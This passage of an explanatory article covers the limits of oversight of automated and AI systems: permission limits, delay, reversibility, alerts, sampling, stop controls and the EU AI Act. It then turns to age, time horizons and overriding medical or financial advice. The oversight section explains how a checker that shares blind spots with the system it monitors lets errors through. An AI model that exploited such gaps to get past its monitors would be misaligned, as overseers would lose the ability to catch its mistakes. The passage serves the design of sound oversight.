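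Limits can also fail because many small permitted actions add up to a harmful one. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in the flash crash could comply with a limit of 2,000 per order by splitting the sale into smaller orders. Knight had a limit on the total, but no software enforced it. People may also set limits so wide that they hardly restrict anything. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permissions, and Anthropic found that many of these allowed practically any command.

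Deliberate delay gives people time to examine a fast action, but it does not reduce the number of decisions they have to review. If the bank holds each loan decision for an hour, 600 new ones still arrive every hour and one reviewer checks only 20. The other 580 either go ahead unchecked or join a growing queue. Delay also slows good decisions, so it makes most sense for actions that are rare, harmful if wrong and not urgent.

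If actions can be reversed, the system does not have to wait for review. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of about a million actions appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the bank's 600 hourly decisions, a reviewer could check each hour's irreversible ones in about 14 minutes. The 0.8% figure is encouraging but uncertain, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and the company couldn't see everything that happened afterwards. An action that is reversible in principle may also become permanent before anyone notices the mistake.

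Undoing an action can harm people who relied on it. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. According to Schapiro, they chose that threshold only after the crash. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price therefore had to bear the loss. Traders told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled affected their willingness to trade. Exchanges have since adopted rules that are set in advance.

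With exception alerts, software selects the cases people should see. Suppose that 1% of the bank's decisions are bad, and the software flags 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. It will then flag about 17 cases an hour, including five of the six bad ones, and one reviewer can check them in 50 minutes. If the software flags 5% of good decisions instead, it will flag about 34 cases an hour and the bank will need a second reviewer. People may start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Knight's emails show that people can also miss a warning nobody has told them to look for.

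The software that selects the cases may also share blind spots with the system it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this as

chance that an error gets through = mean(b) · mean(t) + Cov(b, t),

where b is the chance that one system makes an error on a task and t the chance that the checker misses it. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both do badly on the same tasks. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that b and t are both 1% on easy tasks and 19% on hard ones. Both average 10%, so we might expect 1% of tasks to end in an undetected error. The actual figure is 1.8%.

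Two AI models trained on similar data may share more blind spots than this. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were planted, so the 89% figure may overstate how well automated review catches a Claude agent's own mistakes. Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap in blind spots by comparing how often a checker misses the first system's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. Checking with a different model or conventional testing software can reduce the overlap.

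Random sampling covers cases that trigger no alert. If one reviewer checks a random 20 of the bank's 600 decisions each hour and 1% are bad, the sample will contain a bad decision about once every five hours. This prevents few individual errors, but it can reveal that the whole system has deteriorated. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the next hour's sample has an 88% chance of including at least one bad decision, though the software will have made about 60 by then.

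Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would appear in the sample about once every 500 hours, and in that time the system would have made about 30 such errors. The reviewer also has to recognise the error when it appears. The bank should therefore use alerts to find likely errors and sampling to estimate how many the alerts miss.

A stop control works even when nobody understands the fault, as long as someone is prepared to use it. But it also halts all the useful work, so people are reluctant to use it. They are more likely to act in time if the organisation has agreed beforehand what should trigger a stop. Knight could have used a mismatch between the orders leaving its system and those coming in, but the SEC found that it had no check comparing them. Its system made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, and a system doing that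 needs to be disconnected before anyone looks for the cause.

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a process manually if it could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure could become serious within seconds, she argued, the process needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

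Ghanem would decide whether automation may act alone by considering how much harm an action can do, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily they can verify it and how exposed it is to attackers. Even when it does act alone, people should keep the authority to halt the system, because a shared flaw could affect all of its internal checks. These criteria are more useful than a general requirement for human approval, because they direct people's limited attention to the actions where it can still make a difference.

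### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but leaves much of the method open. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system. They must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly, as Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

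Article 14 does not say how much time a person must have to oversee a decision, or how many decisions one person may oversee. A veto period of half a second would hardly satisfy a duty to make overriding possible, but the article gives no number to help a designer choose between five seconds and five minutes. The bank's lone reviewer might be able to override any of the 600 hourly decisions but not examine them all, and the article's list of abilities does not settle whether that is enough.

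Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that regulators cannot easily see whether a person can really override a system. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, which is much weaker evidence. A company could provide better evidence by measuring how long reviews take, how many cases each person handles and how many planted errors they catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about employment, credit and education. The duties for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The bank in the example therefore has about a year to decide how its reviewer should spend three minutes on each of 20 decisions an hour, and how to handle the other 580.

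## How do time horizons change with age, and when do they justify an override?

People may have good reason to reject automated advice even when it contains no mistakes. An 85-year-old woman, for example, may reasonably decline a screening test that her clinic's software recommends, because the benefit may come too late for her. How often older people are in this position depends on how their view of the future changes with age.

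### How a short future changes what people want

The best-known account is socioemotional selectivity theory, developed by the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen. *Taking time seriously* (1999) divides social goals into acquiring knowledge and regulating emotion. People who see plenty of time ahead prioritize learning and preparation, for example by getting to know strangers who may matter to them later. When time seems short, these efforts are less likely to prove useful, so people turn to goals with an immediate reward, such as being with someone they love.

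The theory attributes this change to how much time people think they have left, not to age itself. If so, a student about to emigrate would choose much as a pensioner does. Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen tested this in 1990 by asking people to choose a companion for half an hour. They could pick someone emotionally close to them, someone who could offer information, or someone who might become important in the future. Older people strongly preferred the close companion, while younger people spread their choices fairly evenly. When younger people imagined they were about to move across the country, they chose the close companion too.

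In *Influence of time on social preferences* (Fung, Carstensen and Lutz, 1999), older people in the United States and Hong Kong no longer preferred familiar company when they imagined a long future. Hong Kong also faced a real deadline, the 1997 handover to China. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before it, younger people did too, but a year afterwards only older people did.

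These experiments are good evidence that age differences in social preferences are not fixed, but weaker evidence about medical or financial choices. Someone about to move away has little time left with particular people, which is a reason to see them even with a long life ahead. The handover may have drawn people towards their families for other reasons, such as political worry.

Surveys support socioemotional selectivity theory less well. Many researchers use a questionnaire called the Future Time Perspective scale to measure how much time people see ahead of them. If a short future makes people concentrate on what they find emotionally rewarding, those who see less time ahead should feel better. But Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge that several studies found no such benefit and some found the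 opposite.

Soylu and Ozekes surveyed 478 Turkish adults aged 50 and over. Those who saw more time ahead had more friends and were more satisfied with their social lives. About half lived in nursing homes, so poor health may have both shortened their horizons and made them unhappy. Carstensen's group suspects a flaw in the scale, which also asks about goals and opportunities and so partly measures optimism. That is plausible, but it would mean that the theory's most widely used questionnaire doesn't measure the theory's central idea very well.

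Emotionally meaningful goals are also hard to define. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed research since 1992 and found that psychologists most often defined them as a preference for positive over negative things, but also used other definitions, such as a preference for close relationships. Having several definitions to choose from makes researchers more likely to find a result that fits the theory.

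### Three measures that need not move together

Researchers use "time horizon" to mean at least three things. Expected time left is how much longer people think they will live. Attention to the future is how much they plan and think about later consequences. Delay discounting is how much less they value a reward because it comes later. Someone who expects to die within five years may still plan those years in detail and happily wait a year for a larger payment.

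To measure delay discounting, researchers usually ask people to choose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. A common formula for the results is hyperbolic:

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k shows how steeply the person discounts. If k is 0.25 per year, $100 in four years is worth 100/(1 + 1) = $50 today, so the person would rather have $60 now. With a k of 0.15, the same $100 is worth $62.50, and the person would wait.

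The formula also predicts that people change their minds as a reward comes closer. Suppose the person with a k of 0.25 must choose between $60 in ten years and $100 in fourteen. These are worth about $17 and $22 today, so the person prefers to wait for the $100. Ten years later, they will want the $60. This reversal would not happen under exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage every year. In *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024) tested 461 American adults with delays of six months to ten years. The hyperbolic formula fitted their answers better than an exponential curve or a straight line.

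Joshua Rutt and Corinna Löckenhoff (2016) gave adults of all ages five common measures of how people see the future. The measures were only loosely related, and the answers formed four separate groups. Older people saw less of their lives ahead of them and imagined future events that were nearer. But they planned for the future as much as younger people did, and they felt more connected to their past and future selves.

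A much larger analysis also found no link between age and attention to the future. Laureiro-Martinez, Trujillo and Unda (2017), in *Time Perspective and Age*, combined 72 studies that used the same questionnaire, with 29,815 participants from 19 countries. Studies with older participants reported less regret about the past and less pleasure-seeking in the present, but similar scores for thinking about the future. However, the mean age was only 28.7, and just 6% of the samples had an average age above 50, so the analysis is good evidence about people between 15 and 50 but provides little evidence about people in their eighties.

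*Temporal discounting across adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022) found no sizeable link between age and delay discounting, the tendency to value rewards less the later they arrive, in 37 studies with 104,737 participants. The correlation was −0.07, so age accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people, and the confidence interval included zero. This gives little support to the idea that people care less about later rewards when they have less time left. The result did not clearly differ between real and hypothetical rewards, or between delays of days and years.

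Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, added newer studies and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and discounting. The sample of 115,496 participants was large enough to show that older people are slightly more patient, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter. The two analyses share many studies, so neither independently confirms the other. Other researchers have reported that discounting becomes steeper again late in life, though Seaman and colleagues found little sign of this.

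A shorter future doesn't make people less patient with money, perhaps because other changes with age cancel out its effect. Bagaïni and colleagues list theories that predict more patience with age, for example because the brain responds less strongly to rewards or because time seems to pass faster. Money may also be a poor test, since people can save it or leave it to their children. In *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) tested 120 people aged 22 to 96 and found that older people discounted the future more steeply when choosing how to spend their time, but not when choosing between sums of money.

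Circumstances also affect how much people discount future rewards. *Age-related differences in delay discounting* (2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80 and found that the groups discounted differently when household income was below $50,000 but not when it was above $80,000. Discounting can change within minutes. In *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (2022), Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined results from 48 articles and found that people chose more farsightedly after imagining future events. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so the average person who had imagined the future was more farsighted than about two thirds of those who hadn't.

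Of the three measures, only expected time left clearly falls with age. Having little time left is also the best reason to reject a recommendation, because people can't enjoy a benefit that comes after their death. Steep discounting is a weaker reason, since people who refuse a treatment only because its benefit is far away may regret it later. People who haven't thought about the future should do so before overriding a recommendation.

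### When does screening come too late?

An automated recommendation depends on an assumed time horizon whenever its harms and benefits come at different times. Cancer screening is a good example because researchers have estimated when the benefit appears. *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (Lee, Boscardin and colleagues, 2013) pooled large randomised trials of mammograms for breast cancer and stool tests for bowel cancer. The trials compared people invited to repeated screening with people who were not.

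| Time since screening began | Breast cancer deaths prevented per 10,000 women | Bowel cancer deaths prevented per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 10.7 years (breast) or 10.3 years (bowel) | 10 | 10 |
| 15 years | 19 | 23 |

The harms come much earlier. According to Lee and colleagues, about 1,000 of 10,000 women who have a mammogram will get a false alarm, 100 will need a biopsy and 10 will be overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosed women have a cancer that would probably never have caused symptoms, and they may be treated unnecessarily. Bowel screening also gives about 1,000 false alarms per 10,000 people, and the follow-up examinations cause serious complications in about three.

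Counting only overdiagnosis as a harm, a woman who expects to live T more years has reason to accept breast screening if

B(T) > w · H,

where B(T) is the number of deaths prevented within T years, H is the number of overdiagnoses and w is how bad she considers an overdiagnosis compared with a death from breast cancer. With H at 10 per 10,000, the advice reverses at a different life expectancy depending on w.

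| How bad an overdiagnosis is compared with a death | Screening is worthwhile if she expects to live at least |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 10.7 years |
| Half as bad | about 5 years |
| One fifth as bad | 3 years |

Most people would probably consider an overdiagnosis much less bad than a death, but the formula leaves out false alarms and biopsies. Considering the harms together, Lee and colleagues recommend encouraging screening for people likely to live more than ten years and discouraging it for those likely to live less than three to five. For people in between, they say the decision should depend on the patient's values.

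In 2001 Louise Walter and Kenneth Covinsky calculated from US life tables that half of women aged 85 would die within about six years and a quarter would live at least 9.6 years. Unless she is seriously ill, the woman in the clinic is therefore probably in the middle zone, where her values should decide. If she dreads the test or would refuse treatment for any cancer it found, she has good reason to override the recommendation. A healthy woman of 60 who disliked the test as much would have a much weaker case.

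The 10.7-year estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 4.4 to 21.6 years, and the mammography trials enrolled nobody over 74. Lee and colleagues also note that screening may prevent symptoms sooner than it prevents deaths, which would shorten the time to benefit. But the figures come from several rounds of screening, so a single test must achieve less.

Life expectancy is also an average. Suppose a woman is equally likely to live 5 more years or 15. Her life expectancy is 10 years, but her expected benefit is the average of 5.1 and 19, or about 12 deaths prevented per 10,000 women like her. If she were certain to live exactly 10 years, the figure would be slightly below 10. Software that only compares life expectancy with time to benefit would treat both cases the same.

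### Statins, and a disagreement about goals

Statins, which lower cholesterol, help much sooner. *Evaluation of Time to Benefit of Statins for the Primary Prevention* (2021) pooled eight trials with 65,383 adults, most of whom had no known heart disease. Treating 100 people aged 50 to 75 for 2.5 years prevented one major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the analysis, treatment prevented 0.3 events per 100 people in the first year and 2.5 within five years.

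Until recently, there was little evidence about statins for people over 75. In the STAREE trial, whose results the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August, 9,971 Australians aged 70 and over received either a statin or a placebo. None had known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. Over about six years, 6.0% of the statin group and 8.3% of the placebo group had a major cardiovascular event.

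GPnotebook's *STAREE trial* gives the rates as 10.9 and 15.5 events per 1,000 person-years, a difference of 4.6 per 1,000, or 0.46 a year for every 100 people treated. At a constant rate, it would take 1/0.46 = 2.2 years to prevent one event per 100 people. It would probably take a little longer in practice because the benefit builds up slowly at first. A healthy 80-year-old would usually live long enough to benefit, so overriding the decision because "I'm too old for this to help" would probably be a mistake.

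But the statin made no clear difference to how long people lived without dementia or lasting physical disability. In the statin group, 12.8% died or developed one of these conditions, compared with 13.6% in the placebo group, a gap that could easily be chance. The American College of Cardiology's *STAREE* (2026) reports one explanation from the researchers, that 80% of the deaths had causes other than cardiovascular disease.

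Two people with the same life expectancy can therefore reasonably respond differently to the same advice. A person who fears a stroke above all has good reason to take the statin, while one who wants more years of independent life and dislikes daily pills has much less reason to. Muscle, liver and diabetes-related problems were more common with the statin, although serious adverse events were equally common in both groups.

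Designers can also change the advice for the same patient by changing the time horizon. A US guideline published in March 2026 recommends that doctors consider the risk of heart attack and stroke over 30 years as well as 10, according to the University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* (2026). Patient Care's *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline Expands Statin Eligibility to 21.5 Million More US Adults* (2026) adds that the 30-year estimate is for people aged 30 to 59. A 45-year-old with a 2% risk over 10 years and a 12% risk over 30 counts as low-risk by the shorter measure but now qualifies for a statin because of the longer one.

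About 13.7 million Americans qualify in this way. The 30-year figure is irrelevant for a 45-year-old with a serious illness who expects to live another ten years. Even for healthy people, the advice rests partly on observational evidence, because no randomised trial has followed low-risk patients for 30 years. Timothy Anderson, who helped write the guideline, calls the choice in this grey zone "a preference-based decision".

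### The same problem in a retirement account

Suppose an investment program advises a 68-year-old to keep most of her savings in shares because it assumes that she won't need the money for 20 years. In a simple model with invented but realistic numbers, the logarithm of the shares' value rises by 0.05 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If each year is independent of the last, the chance that the shares will be worth less than today after T years is

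Φ(−0.05 · √T / 0.18),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 11% for 20 years but 35% for two. If she needs the money in two years to pay for a care home, she should reject the advice even if the program's forecast for shares is perfect. If she wants to leave the money to a grandchild, 20 years may be too short, although she is the same age and has the same life expectancy in both cases.

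### Why this is different from catching a mistake

Overriding a machine because it made an error requires evidence of that error. When the machine assumes a different time horizon from the person's, it may still have every fact right. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, nor would a second program that checks the first but assumes the same horizon. The solution is to ask how far ahead the person is looking and for what purpose, or to show how the advice changes with the answer.

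Organisations that measure overrides can easily confuse the two. If a clinic counts every rejection of medically correct advice as a false alarm, it will record the 85-year-old's refusal as a human error. The planted errors that researchers use to test reviewers don't cover such cases, because each planted error has one right answer for everyone.

People usually have plenty of time for such decisions, but they may not know which time horizon the software uses. Adding "based on your risk over the next 30 years" to "statin advised" shows patients the assumption and gives them something to disagree with.

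People can judge better than any program whether a lower risk of stroke is worth taking a daily pill. But they may be badly wrong about how long they will live, and a calculator that uses their age, illnesses and ability to walk may estimate it better. So someone who rejects screening because "I won't be here in ten years" should check that estimate with a calculator first, unless they would refuse the treatment anyway.

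A refusal can also come from hopelessness. In *The Fatalistic Decision Maker*, Rönnlund, Del Missier and colleagues (2019) tested 346 Swedes aged 60 to 90 on decision tasks, such as applying a given rule to a table of options. Older participants tended to agree more with fatalistic statements like "Fate determines much in my life", and more fatalistic people did worse on the tasks. Fatalism and working memory together accounted for about half of the differences in performance. The study can't show that fatalism causes poor decisions, since people who find decisions difficult may become fatalistic. Still, a doctor who hears "what's the point at my age?" should find out whether the patient has weighed the benefit or feels too hopeless to consider it.

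### Why age is a poor stand-in

Software usually knows a person's date of birth, but age can be a poor guide to their time horizon. By Walter and Covinsky's figures, a quarter of women aged 75 would live at least 17 more years and a quarter less than seven. More than half would live longer than the 10.7 years in the breast screening estimate. A program that stopped recommending mammograms at 75 would therefore be wrong for many healthy women. They would have as good a reason to override it as a very ill woman of 65 would have to override a recommendation to be screened.

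Carstensen and Hal Hershfield argue that time left in life predicts many outcomes better than age, which they call "an increasingly poor predictor of social, cognitive, and physical functioning" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Years Left, Not Lived, Motivate Older People*). As the statin trial shows, medical advice also needs to account for people's goals, which can differ even among people with equally long futures.

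The new statin guideline has a similar weakness at older ages. More than 90% of Americans in their seventies now qualify, including some who are likely to die within a year. Based on the earlier trials, treating 1,000 people for one year prevents about three cardiovascular events. Under the guideline, doctors and patients are meant to decide together, which should identify many of the patients with so little time left, but an automatic prompt based only on eligibility would not.

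### When the effects fall on other people

Sometimes the person who decides is not the person who lives with the result. A 70-year-old doctor who reviews an automated recommendation for a 30-year-old patient should use the patient's time horizon, but it is less clear whether people manage to do this. *Do people value their own future health differently from others' future health?* (1999) describes an experiment in which people said how much additional ill health they would accept later in return for delaying its start. Half answered for themselves and half for others. The median discount rates were almost identical, at 6.1% a year for people's own health and 6.2% for others' health.

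At a discount rate of 6.1% a year, a year of illness ten years from now counts only 55% as much as one today. People seem to discount others' future health no more steeply than their own, which is reassuring, but they may be applying their own impatience to people who don't share it. A doctor can avoid this by asking the patient how they weigh future health against present health.

Suppose planning software advises a town to build an expensive flood wall that will last 80 years, and the council can reject it for a cheaper one that will last 20. Some of the people the longer-lasting wall would protect haven't been born yet, so the council can't ask them. Critics might worry that older councillors would prefer the cheaper wall because they won't live to see it fail.

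The evidence gives this worry little support. Older people discount money about as much as younger people do, and they may be slightly more generous. In 13 articles with 2,997 participants, Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between age and giving money away in experiments. They regard this effect as trivial too, but the confidence interval reaches 0.21, so it seems fairer to call it small and uncertain. *Age-related changes in the role of social motivation* (Isaacowitz, Freund and colleagues, 2021) also describes a rise with age in altruistic motives and in generativity (concern for guiding and providing for the next generation).

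A shorter time horizon may even make people think more about others. *Age differences in the understanding of wealth and power* (2016) reports that older adults were more likely than younger ones to want wealth and power to benefit other people, and that differences in how much time they saw ahead of them statistically explained this gap. But people can express such wishes without giving anything up, and the experiments with money mostly involve people alive today. Neither is strong evidence of whether a 75-year-old councillor would raise taxes to protect people in 2100.

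People of any age may find it hard to take suffering far in the future seriously. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* suggests this is partly because future events are harder to imagine vividly, which weakens the emotional response to them. If so, showing councillors a picture of the flooded town in 60 years might improve their judgement more than replacing an old councillor with a young one.

Philosophers and economists disagree about how much the distant future should count. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern largely agreed and discounted future welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. William Nordhaus objected that this rate didn't match how people save and invest,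 and used 1.5% in his own model at the time. Stern and Nordhaus also made a separate adjustment because future people may be richer.

The welfare of someone living 100 years from now counts 90% as much as ours at Stern's rate, 23% at Nordhaus's and only 0.3% at the 6.1% that people applied to health. How people save for themselves is weak evidence of what they owe to others, though Nordhaus has a point that a government can't ignore what its citizens are willing to pay. A councillor who applied a personal rate of 6% to the flood wall would give almost no weight to the people it will protect in a century.

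Some argue that those who will live longest with a decision should have more say in it. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested giving younger voters more weight for this reason. His argument about incentives is reasonable, since younger people have more to lose from a bad long-term decision. Opponents reply that equal votes express equal citizenship, and that older people often care about descendants who will outlive today's young voters. If age hardly predicts patience or generosity, weighting votes by age would also be a crude way to protect the future.

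A decision-maker's own horizon should therefore count only for the effects that fall on that person. An 80-year-old widow may reject an expensive roof that will last 50 years if she plans to have the house demolished, but if her daughter will live there, the daughter's horizon matters more. For the flood wall, the councillors' life expectancies should not count. Their terms of office may be a bigger problem, because a 40-year-old who leaves the council in two years can escape blame for a cheap wall as easily as an 80-year-old colleague.
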